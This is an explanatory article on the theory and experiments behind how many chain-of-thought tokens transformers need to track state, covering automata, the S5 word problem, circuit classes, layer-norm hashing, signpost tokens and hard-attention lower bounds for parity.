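# How many chain-of-thought steps transformers need to simulate automata and compose group elements

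## What state tracking is and what a generated token adds

State tracking is the task of working out a system's final state from its starting state and an ordered list of updates. Language models do this when they follow a character through a story, a variable through a program or a piece across a chessboard. Most of these models are transformers, neural networks that do a fixed amount of serial computation for each token (a word or word fragment) they produce. A transformer can also write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought or simply a chain, before it answers. Researchers have tried to establish, through proofs and experiments, how long the chain must be for a given state-tracking problem.

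A small example with five people in five rooms shows the difficulty. Ana starts in room 1, Ben in room 2, Cleo in room 3, Dev in room 4 and Eli in room 5. The occupants of rooms 1 and 2 trade places, then those of rooms 2 and 4, then those of rooms 3 and 5, and finally those of rooms 4 and 5.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eli |
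| Swap 1 and 2 | Ben | Ana | Cleo | Dev | Eli |
| Swap 2 and 4 | Ben | Dev | Cleo | Ana | Eli |
| Swap 3 and 5 | Ben | Dev | Eli | Ana | Cleo |
| Swap 4 and 5 | Ben | Dev | Eli | Cleo | Ana |

Ana ends in room 5. The third swap does not move her, but we can tell this only if we know she is in room 4 then, which depends on the first two swaps. Order also matters, because the same four swaps in reverse put her in room 2.

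### Automata, groups and the word problem

The rooms behave as a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Its states are the 120 possible arrangements of five people, its input symbols are the 10 possible swaps, and its table has 1,200 entries. If q<sub>t−1</sub> is the state before update t, σ<sub>t</sub> is the update and δ is the table, then q<sub>t</sub> = δ(q<sub>t−1</sub>, σ<sub>t</sub>). Tracking only Ana takes five states, one for each room she might be in.

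The smallest interesting automaton has two states. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes it as a light switch that flips on input 1 and does not change on input 0. After a string of bits, the position of the switch shows whether the number of 1s is even or odd, which is called the string's parity.

Algebra gives a second description of state tracking, based on the updates. Doing one swap and then another produces a single rearrangement of the rooms, which can be combined with further rearrangements. A group is a set of elements with a rule that combines any two of them into an element of the set. Bracketing makes no difference to the result, one element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 rearrangements of five items form the group S5. The 60 that an even number of swaps can produce form a smaller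 group inside it, A5, which contains the combined result of the four swaps above. Parity corresponds to a group of two elements, "flip" and "do nothing".

The word problem of a group is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements in order. (In another branch of algebra, the same name refers to deciding whether two strings of symbols denote the same element.) The product is the same however the sequence is bracketed, so it doesn't have to be computed from left to right. The first two swaps together send the occupant of room 1 to room 4, of room 2 to room 1 and of room 4 to room 2. The last two send room 3 to room 4, room 4 to room 5 and room 5 to room 3. Combining these two results takes Ana from room 1 to room 4 and then to room 5, as before, in two rounds of work instead of the four in the table.

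The difficulty of a group's word problem depends on whether the group is solvable. The commutator of two elements a and b is the result of doing a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b. In a commutative group, order doesn't matter, so everything cancels, but in other groups something may be left over. The commutators generate a group, whose own commutators generate another, and so on. If this process eventually reaches a group containing only the identity, the element that changes nothing, then the original group is solvable and can be built up in layers from commutative groups. The groups of rearrangements of three or four items are solvable, but S5, the group of rearrangements of five items, is not, because its commutators generate A5 and the commutators of A5 generate A5 again.

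Chess and computer programs both contain this structure. Merrill and colleagues translated each element of S5 into a fixed series of chess moves that permutes five pieces, so a model that could follow every game from only the source and target squares of each move could also compose permutations. (Standard notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier.) *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates to program variables into four levels: setting a variable once, overwriting it, changing it based on its own old value, and exchanging values between variables. Only exchanges, such as swapping x and y, involve groups like S5. Overwriting cannot be undone, so the general theory uses monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses.

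### One forward pass

A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention heads at a position score that position and the ones before it, convert the scores into weights, and use them to average the previous layer's vectors. Ordinary, or softmax, attention gives every one of these positions some weight. Hard attention, a simplification that theorists use, puts all the weight on the position with the highest score. A small feedforward network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

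Every vector in a layer depends only on the layer below, so a layer can compute all its positions in parallel. A longer list of swaps therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps. A six-layer transformer has six sequential steps whether the list contains four swaps or four thousand.

With one layer per update, such a network could handle only six updates. The pairing method halves the number of elements left to combine in each round, so ten rounds are enough for about a thousand updates. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that transformers can simulate every finite automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of the input length. But a network with a fixed number of layers can still use this method only up to some input length. For solvable groups, cleverer methods need only a constant number of layers, and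 the next question is whether such a method exists for S5.

### AC0, TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists study limits of this sort with Boolean circuits, networks of gates in which each gate computes one bit from the bits that feed into it. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, so it measures the number of serial steps, much like the number of layers in a transformer. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n, and study how the number of gates and the depth grow with n.

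Three classes of problems matter here, and in all of them the number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Adding two binary numbers is in AC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s that parity is not in AC0. Barrington (1986) recounts this in his doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs*.

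TC0 also has constant depth but adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Circuits with these gates can count the 1s in their input, which makes parity easy to compute.

NC1 circuits have at most two inputs per gate, but their depth can grow as the logarithm of n. The pairing method fits this description, so the word problem of every finite group lies in NC1. NC1 also contains TC0.

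A transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles a constant-depth circuit. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that circuits in TC0 can simulate any log-precision transformer that answers in a single pass. Log precision means that each number has a number of bits proportional to log n, just enough to give each position its own index. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to softmax attention with a number of bits polynomial in n, so this added precision does not get past the TC0 limit. Hard attention has a lower limit, AC0, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025).

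The TC0 bound concerns exact answers on inputs of every length, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a log-precision transformer may well solve hard problems when the input length n is small. The bound is also only an upper bound on what transformers can compute, and a trained network may fall well short of it.

Barrington proved that the word problem of any fixed non-solvable group, such as S5, is complete for NC1, meaning that it lies in NC1 and that AC0 circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. The translation uses commutators as AND gates. Suppose a rearrangement a is applied only if condition A holds, and a rearrangement b only if condition B holds. The sequence is to apply a, apply b, undo a, and undo b. If either condition fails, every item returns to its original position. If both hold, the result is the commutator of a and b. In S5, one can choose two cyclic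 shifts of all five items whose commutator is also a cyclic shift of all five, so the output of one gate can serve as the input of the next, however many gates follow. Each level of gates multiplies the length of the sequence by four, so with logarithmically many levels the length stays polynomial.

A TC0 solution for S5 would therefore give one for every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has even shown unconditionally that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. So the claim that a transformer cannot compose long permutations without a chain of thought depends on the conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1, which *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still lists as an assumption.

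### What a generated token adds

The theorem on single passes does not cover a transformer that reads its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define that case as follows. Let f be the function that one forward pass computes, from a string of tokens to the next token. Start with the input x, and at every step append f of the string so far:

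f<sup>0</sup>(x) = x, f<sup>k+1</sup>(x) = f<sup>k</sup>(x) · f(f<sup>k</sup>(x)),

where the dot stands for joining strings end to end. Each new pass can attend to the input, to all the tokens generated so far and to the vectors computed at those positions.

Within one pass, the first layer cannot use what the last layer computes at any position. Generating a token removes this restriction, because the token becomes input to the first layer in the next pass. A six-layer network that writes four tokens and then an answer runs five passes, or thirty layers in series. If it writes Ana's room after each swap (2, 4, 4, 5), each pass needs only the previous room and the next swap. A chain of thought can track any automaton the same way, by writing its state after each input.

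The gain depends on how the number of generated tokens grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers generating a logarithmic number of tokens can solve only problems in L, the class solvable with logarithmic memory. They also proved that with a polynomial number, suitably designed transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. Since L contains NC1, the first bound leaves open whether a logarithmic chain is enough to compose elements of S5.

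Their "decoding step" is one generated token, whereas a step in the chain is one written state update, which may take several tokens. In the room example, the chain "2, 4, 4, 5" has four steps and, if each digit is a token, about four tokens. Listing all five occupants after every swap keeps the four steps but takes at least twenty tokens, and full sentences would take more. For an automaton of fixed size, this only multiplies the length by a constant, since a single token can stand for a whole state. The difference grows with the size of the state, because writing out the arrangement of fifty people takes fifty names.

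How many steps a transformer needs can also mean three things. We can prove that a number of steps is sufficient by giving one setting of the network's weights that always produces the right answer with a chain of that length. Proving that a number is necessary requires showing that no setting works with fewer steps, and such proofs hold only for a stated model of attention and sometimes only under a conjecture. The number of steps that trained models use must be found by experiment, since training may miss a short solution that exists or settle on a longer chain than the task requires.

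Whether a transformer can compute parity with zero chain-of-thought steps depends on the type of attention and on whether its weights are constructed or learned. Liu and colleagues constructed a single layer that does so with ordinary attention. The attention counts the 1s, and the feedforward network, if wide enough for the counts that occur, computes the remainder after division by two. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no hard-attention transformer can recognise parity at all lengths without a chain unless its number of layers or heads grows with the input length. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity without a chain, the networks did almost perfectly on strings like those in training but lost accuracy on longer strings and on unfamiliar counts of 1s.

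## One written state per event: a chain that simulates any automaton

Writing Ana's room after each swap, as in the chain "2, 4, 4, 5", takes n steps for n updates, and about n tokens if a single token can name a state. To show that a chain of this length is enough for any finite automaton, we must check that one fixed set of weights can carry out every step on lists of every length.

### One step of the chain

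Suppose the transformer has read the list of four swaps and written "1, 2, 4", which are Ana's starting room and her rooms after the first two swaps. It must now write her room after the third swap, which exchanges the occupants of rooms 3 and 5.

The next pass starts at the last token written, which encodes "room 4". An attention head there finds the third swap in the input and copies it, so the vector now holds both the current state and the update. The feedforward network looks up this pair in the transition table, which gives room 4 as the next state. The output layer writes "4", and that token starts the following pass.

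The lookup is easy because the table is finite. Tracking Ana alone takes 50 entries, five rooms times ten swaps, and a feedforward network can store them by giving each entry its own unit, which becomes active only when both the room and the swap match. Tracking all five people takes 1,200 units, which is still a fixed number. (Trained networks may compute the next state in other ways.)

The hard part is finding the right swap. Attention compares the contents of vectors, and a long list will contain the same swap many times, so the head cannot identify the third swap by its content alone. It also needs information that the chain has reached its third step and that a certain input token is the third swap. The token the head needs is always n positions back, where n is the number of swaps, so a head that always looked back four positions would be right only for lists of four swaps.

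### The layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this problem by using attention to count positions. They put a start marker before the input. At the j-th swap, an attention head averages over the j tokens before the swap, with value 1 for the marker and 0 for every other token, which gives 1/j. At a generated token, the head averages only over the marker and the earlier generated tokens. In the example, the newest token is the "4" in "1, 2, 4", so the head averages over the marker, the "1" and the "2", which gives 1/3. The network must now find the input position that also holds 1/3.

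An attention score is an inner product, and simply multiplying the two fractions gives the wrong answer, because 1/3 × 1/j is always largest at j = 1. What makes the match possible is layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers that shifts a vector so that its entries average zero and then rescales it to length one. Merrill and Sabharwal apply it to the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and use the result as a code for the number x. They call this the layer-norm hash. The inner product of the codes for a and b is

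(ab + 1) / √((a² + 1)(b² + 1)),

which is the cosine of the angle between the arrows (a, 1) and (b, 1). It equals 1 if a = b and is smaller otherwise. For the third step of the chain the scores come out as follows.

| Input position j | Fraction held there | Plain product with 1/3 | Score with the layer-norm hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.167 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 1.000 |
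| 4 | 1/4 | 0.083 | 0.997 |

A head that reads the position with the highest score therefore finds the third swap. The network sets the keys of generated tokens to zero, so the head can read only from the input.

Their theorem covers every regular language, meaning every set of strings that some finite automaton accepts. For each one, some transformer takes n + 1 decoding steps to decide whether an input of length n belongs to the language, n to update the state and one to give the verdict. The same weights work at all lengths, and the network needs no position encodings (vectors that mark each token's position). A log-precision transformer without a chain can recognize only languages in TC0, so the theorem implies that a chain of linear length adds power if TC0 ≠ NC1.

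The proof uses an idealised transformer with saturated attention, meaning that each head divides its weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score and gives the others none. The transformer can also apply layer normalisation to a chosen part of a vector, instead of the whole vector as in the usual design. Its numbers have logarithmic precision.

Saturated attention matters because the scores lie very close together. In the table, the nearest wrong position already scores 0.997. At the hundredth step, the formula puts the nearest wrong position about five billionths below the right one. Saturated attention still picks the right position, but softmax attention would split its weight almost evenly between the two unless the network multiplied its scores by a factor that grew with the length of the input.

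### Chain length and circuit size

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoid the search by storing the addresses in the position encodings. Their result is also more general, covering any Boolean circuit with a polynomial number of gates. They number the gates so that each comes after the gates that feed into it, and the transformer writes one gate's value per token. The encoding at each position contains the number of the current gate, the type of the next gate, and the numbers of the two gates or inputs that the next gate reads. Attention fetches those two values, the feedforward network combines them, and the transformer writes the result. A problem that T gates can solve therefore needs a chain no longer than a constant multiple of T. As in the chain of rooms, the next pass can use each written value starting at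 its first layer, so the circuit can be far deeper than the network.

A circuit whose size grows linearly with the input can simulate an automaton, since it can compute each transition with the same small block of gates. This gives a second proof that a linear chain suffices. But each token here represents a single gate, and one state update takes several. For parity, each bit requires an exclusive-or, which we can build from one OR gate, two AND gates and one NOT gate, so the chain takes n steps and about 4n tokens.

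The numbers in Li and colleagues' circuit construction need only a constant number of bits, but its vectors must grow in proportion to log n to hold the gate indices, and its weights can differ for every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's network keeps the same weights for all lengths but must average exactly over long stretches of text, which the number formats used in practice may not permit. Li and colleagues note that BF16, the 16-bit format of the language model Llama 2, has no number between 256 and 258, so it cannot represent uniform attention over 257 tokens.

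Li and colleagues show that, if the vectors may grow polynomially with n and the numbers have logarithmic precision, a chain of T tokens can solve exactly the problems that circuits of T + 1 gates can solve, up to constant factors. Each gate may be a whole TC0 computation and corresponds to one pass of the transformer. The number of tokens a problem needs therefore depends on how many TC0 computations must run in sequence, where each can use the results of all earlier ones.

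The same authors trained small transformers on permutation composition. The input is a list of permutations, each written as five numbers, and the chain gives the running product after each one. If the list starts with 2 3 1 4 5 and continues with 1 2 4 3 5, the second product in the chain is 2 3 4 1 5. Each step takes at least five tokens because a product is five numbers. They compared three transformers. One wrote this chain, one learned from the answer alone, and one had to predict the running products at the input positions without writing them into its own input. The third condition separates the benefit of the extra training signal from the benefit of the chain. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. With a chain, the transformers solved the task once their depth passed a small threshold.

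To save computation, the researchers gave the trained network the correct chain and checked whether it predicted every token. This is a fair test if the network always writes its most probable token, because a network that passes would also produce the chain unaided. They trained and tested each network on a single sequence length, so the experiment did not measure performance on longer inputs.

### Learning a chain that keeps working

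Merrill and Sabharwal state that their theorem does not show that transformers can learn to use such chains. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a single-layer transformer can learn to use them through gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps.

In their task, the input is a list of equations such as x<sub>1</sub> = g<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>0</sub>) and x<sub>2</sub> = g<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>), followed by the value of x<sub>0</sub>. The chain states the value of x<sub>1</sub>, then x<sub>2</sub>, and so on, with one clause for each update. Each clause is five tokens long, three of them blank, and the model produces all five at once. Every variable in a problem has its own name, drawn at random from a large vocabulary, so the model doesn't have to count.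 After writing the value of x<sub>2</sub>, it can look for the equation that applies an action to x<sub>2</sub>.

The feedforward network first trains on problems with one update, while the attention weights stay fixed, and learns to apply an action to a value. The attention layer then trains on problems with two updates and learns to find the right clauses. How far the trained model generalizes to longer problems depends on the group.

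For a cyclic group, such as the six rotations of a six-hour clock, exactly one action leads from any state to any other, so training on problems with one and two updates is enough to solve problems with up to about d<sup>c</sup> updates, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. For the symmetric group, which contains all permutations of the states, the guarantee is much weaker and covers only problems up to twice as long as the longest in training.

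Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how sharply attention concentrates. In S5, 24 of the 120 permutations send room 1 to room 4. If the head gives some weight to a wrong clause containing one of these 24, the answer is still right, so training does little to remove that weight. Longer lists have more wrong clauses, and the stray weight on them adds up. They prove that the weight outside the two relevant clauses shrinks as the vocabulary grows in the cyclic case, but only that it stays below a small constant in the symmetric case.

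Counting such clauses cannot be the whole explanation. In a cyclic group with five elements, a randomly drawn clause contains the right action one time in five, the same fraction as 24 in 120 for the symmetric group. But the feedforward network learns a separate neuron for each pair of action and state in cyclic groups, whereas in symmetric groups one neuron responds to all the permutations that send a given state to a given next state.

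The theorem for symmetric groups guarantees that the length can double, but it does not prove that longer problems fail. The evidence for that comes from experiments. Models trained on short problems from C6, the cyclic group with six elements, remained almost perfect at much greater lengths, while models trained on S5 generalised poorly.

The researchers also proved that repeated self-training can get around this weakness. In each round, the model solves problems twice as long as before and trains on its own answers. After a number of rounds proportional to log d, it can handle about d updates, the longest problems possible when no two variables share a name. In the S5 experiments, several rounds raised performance to the level of the cyclic task.

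These proofs cover a very simple network. Only two of the 25 blocks of its attention matrix can change, and the training schedule teaches the two skills separately. Accuracy is averaged over the steps of a chain, with the correct earlier answers given.

### What a fixed vocabulary permits

The vocabulary in that proof must grow with problem length because each variable needs its own name. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) showed in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings can solve only problems in TC0 if it must learn its chains from short examples and generalize to every length. This is the same limit that applies to a single pass without a chain.

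The theorem is about an idealised learner from earlier work on length generalization, which is given all correct chains up to some length and chooses the simplest transformer that reproduces them. The transformer must come from a restricted class in which the way two positions interact may depend on the distance between them, but only up to a fixed distance. Researchers use a small programming language called C-RASP to describe the tasks on which such a learner can generalise. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that have some property, compares the counts, and uses the comparisons to choose the next token. In practice, transformers also tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program, but not on tasks without one.

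In the proof, Alice has the input, and Bob writes the chain without seeing it. A C-RASP program uses a fixed number of counts, for instance the number of 1s so far, and Alice sends Bob the value of each count at the last few positions of the input. That is all he needs, since every later change in the counts comes from tokens he writes himself. If the input has N symbols, each count takes about log N bits, so the message has O(log N) bits and there are only polynomially many possible messages. A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table of all possible messages. The problem is therefore in TC0, however long Bob's chain is.

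Parity needs only one count, but the result of composing swaps in S5 depends on their order, which a few dozen counts cannot preserve. Recording a thousand swaps, each chosen from ten possibilities, takes about 3,300 bits, while a count up to a thousand takes ten bits.

The theorem requires no unproven assumption, but applying it to S5 requires assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1, because otherwise S5 would lie in TC0. For any problem outside TC0, the learner will repeatedly fail at some test lengths that grow with the training length, at an unspecified rate. A model trained on 30 swaps may therefore still succeed on 50. The proof covers transformers with absolute position encodings or none. Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure with rotary and ALiBi encodings, two common ways of marking relative position, because C-RASP can express those too.

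Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer also has a fixed vocabulary and follows S5 at every length. The two theorems are compatible because theirs is an existence proof, which let them choose the weights. They chose weights that compare positions precisely enough to pick out one token at any distance, even if its neighbour scores a few billionths lower. The idealised learner's class excludes such comparisons, because positions must stop interacting beyond some fixed distance and attention scores are rounded. Training on short chains therefore cannot lead this learner to weights that work at every length.

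### Signposts and traces that log changes

Kraus and colleagues use parity to show that the chain's format matters even inside TC0. For the input 1101, the usual chain writes the running parity after every bit, with E for even and O for odd, giving O E E O. To continue it, the model must find the next unread bit, the same search for which Merrill and Sabharwal needed the hash. The alternative chain starts with E and adds a letter only when the parity changes, so it has one more letter than the input has 1s. For 1101 it is E O E O, and the last letter is the answer.

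The model alternates between E and O until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input, then stops and copies the last letter. This requires no search, and a C-RASP program can do it. On random bits, this chain is about half as long as the usual one, but on a string of n 1s it has n + 1 letters, so its worst-case length is still linear. Under hard attention, parity provably needs a linear chain. In the experiments, transformers trained on strings of up to 30 bits stayed accurate up to 60 bits with the new format but failed with the usual one.

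For problems outside TC0, Kraus and colleagues drop the fixed vocabulary. They place a different marker, called a signpost token, after each input symbol, and the chain repeats these markers. When the chain reaches the third symbol, the model writes the third signpost, and attention can find the symbol by matching the identical token, without arithmetic on positions. The variable names in Huang and colleagues' experiments serve the same purpose.

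Signposts do not help when the model needs the latest value of something that has changed several times. Suppose the chain records each new occupant of room 4, first Dev, then Ana, then Cleo. A search for "room 4" finds all three, and the model must somehow pick the most recent. Kraus and colleagues therefore log each change together with the old value, as "Dev to Ana" and then "Ana to Cleo". For each person, the model adds 1 if they started in the room, adds 1 for every arrival and subtracts 1 for every departure. Dev and Ana come to 0 and Cleo comes to 1, so Cleo is in room 4. The order of the entries no longer matters, and the idealised learner can generalise this counting.

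With both devices, the learner can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, and generalise to inputs of every length. For a machine with one tape, the chain has four tokens per step (the change made, the new state, the signpost of the current cell and a separator), followed by the output. An automaton is a Turing machine that reads its input once from left to right, so simulating one takes about 4n tokens before the answer.

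The model needs signposts for inputs longer than any it saw in training. The researchers therefore start the numbering at a random point in each training example, so that the model is also trained on the high numbers. They note that a real model has a limited context window, so half as many signposts as the window has tokens would be enough.

Kraus and colleagues tested the formats on S5 with a six-layer transformer of about 25 million parameters. Five objects begin in five variables, and each update swaps the contents of two of them. Training used up to 30 swaps and testing up to 60. Each written step took many tokens, and the number depended on the format. The counts below come from the published sample traces.

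| Format | What the chain writes for each swap | Tokens per swap | Tokens for 30 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The swap and the contents of all five variables | 14 | 420 |
| Signposts | The same, with a signpost for the swap and for each variable in it | 20 | 600 |
| Signposts and changes | The swap with its signposts, and the two changes | 13, and about 125 at the end | about 515 |

In the last 125 tokens, the model computes the final contents by comparing arrivals and departures for each object in each variable. With signposts, the models generalised to 1.7 times the training length, or about 50 swaps. Logging changes also improved the results notably, and the plain format did worse than either. When training used up to 50 swaps, only one training run generalised, and it used both signposts and logged changes. The researchers suspect that the models needed more training, since the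 longer chains took more tokens and made learning noisier.

The experimental setup somewhat favours the method. For each format, the researchers tried three settings with seven random seeds and reported the best three seeds, chosen on validation data that included lengths beyond the training range. They also gave the signposts and comparison tokens seven times the normal weight in training. The results are better evidence of what a format makes possible than of what a typical training run will achieve.

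Kraus and colleagues recorded the first error in each chain on a simpler version of the task, with only two kinds of object. Some models copied the wrong swap or signpost, and others copied the swap correctly but updated the contents wrongly. Signposts greatly reduced the copying errors. On long lists, wrong updates became the main failure for both the plain chain and the chain with signposts, but stayed rare for the chain that logged changes. The theory predicts this pattern, since signposts let the model find the input symbol and the log lets it find the latest value.

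The researchers also tested signposts on three existing language models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). The prompts used ordinary numbers as markers and included five worked examples. Signposts generally raised accuracy on lists of 10 to 30 swaps, with larger gains on longer lists. Without signposts, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing on the longer lists because they stopped following the instructions.

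## Parity under hard attention: a proof that the chain must be linear

All the chains described so far grow in proportion to the number of updates, apart from special cases such as a parity chain that skips the 0s. Parity has only two states, and ordinary attention with hand-set weights can compute it without a chain. But *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang, Rofin and Hahn, ICML 2025) proves that a transformer with hard attention needs a number of chain tokens proportional to the length of the bit string to compute parity. The proof doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture such as TC0 ≠ NC1.

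### Hard attention as a model

Under hard attention, each head reads only the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks one, such as the leftmost. Softmax attention comes close to this when one score is far above the others. Scores of 5, 3 and 3 give softmax weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the network multiplies these scores by ten, the first position gets all but about four billionths of the weight.

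Amiri and colleagues give two reasons for using this model. Mathematicians have good tools for proving lower bounds about it, and studies of trained language models have found that many heads concentrate on a few positions. The model captures only part of what softmax heads can do, because they can also spread their weight evenly to compute an average, which is how ordinary attention counts 1s. A hard-attention head cannot do this.

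The model has few other restrictions. The feedforward network may compute any function, the position encodings may be arbitrary, the vectors may get wider as the input gets longer, each input length may have its own transformer, and the chain may use an unlimited vocabulary. Only the input alphabet, the number of layers and the number of heads must stay bounded. This makes the result stronger, since a chain that is too short for this model is also too short for any more realistic transformer with hard attention. Chain length here includes the answer, and the bound applies to the longest chain that the transformer writes on any input of a given length.

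### Why reading one position at a time proves nothing

A linear lower bound is plausible but not obvious. Parity depends on every bit and a hard-attention head reads one position, which suggests that the transformer needs about one step per bit, or at least one step for every few bits if it has several heads.

The AND function, which outputs 1 only if every bit is 1, shows why this argument fails. AND also depends on every bit, but a single head can compute it in one pass by scoring 0s higher than 1s. The head then reads a 0 if the string contains one, so reading a 1 means that all the bits are 1. This works for any input length because the whole input helps determine which position the head reads. To prove a lower bound for parity, we have to show that no scoring scheme can do something similar.

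Setting one bit to 0 is enough to determine AND, but parity is undetermined until every bit is set. A related measure is sensitivity, the number of bits in a given input that would change the output if flipped individually. Parity has an average sensitivity of N over all strings of N bits, because every flip changes the answer. The average for AND is 2N/2<sup>N</sup>, or about 0.02 for ten bits, because a flip changes the answer only when the string is all 1s or the flipped bit is its only 0.

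Hahn used this difference in his earlier proof that hard attention cannot compute parity without a chain. He fixed some of the input bits so that the heads attended to them and the network ignored almost all the others. A restriction is a choice of which positions to fix and what values to give them, leaving the rest free.

### The proof

The first part of the proof considers only the input, before the transformer has written anything. For any fraction C below 1, some restriction leaves at least a fraction C of the positions free and makes every vector at the input positions, in every layer, depend on at most c of the free bits. The bound c depends on C and on the size of the network and the input alphabet, but not on the input length N.

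The construction goes through the network one layer at a time. Certain input symbols can get high scores from many heads at once, so fixing them makes those heads attend to them instead of free bits that can never score as high. Each vector in the first layer then depends on only a few free bits, and the argument repeats with these vectors as inputs to the next layer. In Hahn's version, each of L layers requires fixing about 1 − C<sup>1/L</sup> of the input, which is 2.6 percent per layer for C = 0.9 and four layers. The proof picks a restriction at random and shows that it has the required properties with probability above zero, so a suitable restriction exists. Earlier proofs that parity is not in AC0 used random restrictions in the same way.

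Hahn's theorem covered only the network's final output. Amiri and colleagues needed a single restriction that works for all the vectors, because a generated token can attend to any input position at any layer.

The second part freezes the chain one token at a time, so that the chain is the same whatever the free bits are. Suppose the first few tokens are already frozen. The pass that writes the next token starts from the latest one, which is frozen, so the first head in the first layer always has the same query. For each position, we compute the highest score it could get under any setting of the free bits, and we choose the position where this maximum is largest. If that position is in the chain, its score is already frozen and the head reads it. If it is in the input, its vector depends on at most c free bits, and we fix those bits to the values that produce the maximum. Fixing bits can't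 raise any other position's maximum, so the head reads the chosen position whatever the remaining free bits are.

The same step works for the next head and then for the next layer. With H heads in each of L layers, freezing one token costs at most c·H·L free bits. (The first token costs at most c·L, because its pass starts from an input position where each vector already depends on at most c free bits.) Freezing M tokens therefore costs at most c·H·L·M bits, and the answer is one of those tokens. If any free bit is left, we can flip it. The true parity changes, but the transformer's answer does not, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings. A transformer that always gets parity right must have a chain long enough to use up all the free bits:

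M ≥ CN / (c·H·L).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the input has 10,000 bits and a restriction leaves 0.9 of them, or 9,000, free. Let c be 5, and let the network have four layers with four heads each, so H·L is 16. Freezing one token then requires fixing at most 5 × 16 = 80 bits. Freezing a chain of 112 tokens fixes at most 8,960 bits and leaves at least 40 free, so the transformer must fail on some string. It therefore needs at least 113 tokens. For 20,000 bits, the same calculation gives 225.

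A value of 5 makes the theorem look much stronger than it is. In the proof, each layer replaces c by c·(2<sup>c</sup>·k·H + 1), where k is a whole number that depends on the share of bits left free. Even with one head and k = 1, c grows from 1 to 3 after one layer, to 27 after two and to about 3.6 billion after three. The theorem therefore establishes how the chain must grow with input length, but for a network with dozens of layers it gives no useful minimum chain length for inputs of practical length.

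Freezing a token is equally hard whatever the size of the vocabulary, so richer tokens, such as ones that record both the parity and the number of bits read, cannot make the chain sublinear. The theorem still allows a constant-factor saving, as when each token covers several bits. The tokens must also carry content, because the paper proves that no polynomial number of filler tokens is enough for parity under hard attention.

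The argument works for any function whose answer stays undetermined when a large share of the input is fixed. The researchers use it to prove linear lower bounds for finding the middle digit of a product, finding the median of a list of numbers, and deciding whether a directed graph has a path between two given points. The graph problem is close to state tracking. They turn a bit string into a graph with two points for each position, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A 0 adds two edges that keep the parity the same, and a 1 adds two edges that switch it. The string has even parity exactly when a path leads from the first "even" point to the last one. This graph is the two-state automaton from the light switch example, with a copy of each state at every position.

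### Two kinds of automata

For finite automata in general, the researchers prove that a hard-attention transformer can recognize the automaton's language with no chain if the language is in AC0, and otherwise needs a chain of at least linear length. So no regular language has a minimum chain length that grows as the logarithm or the square root of the input length.

The state of a lamp with separate on and off buttons depends only on the last button pressed, so an attention head that scores later presses higher can read it in one pass. A light switch that changes state with every press tracks parity, and simulating it under hard attention requires a chain of thought that grows linearly with the number of presses.

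The proof of the linear case uses an algebraic theorem that Barrington and three colleagues published in 1992. If a regular language is not in AC0, there are two strings of equal length, u and v, such that u moves the automaton one place around a cycle of k states and v returns it to its starting state. For an input built from these blocks, the answer depends on the number of u's modulo k. This count modulo k can still take any value as long as k − 1 of the blocks are free. The chain must therefore be linear in the number of blocks, and so in the length of the input.

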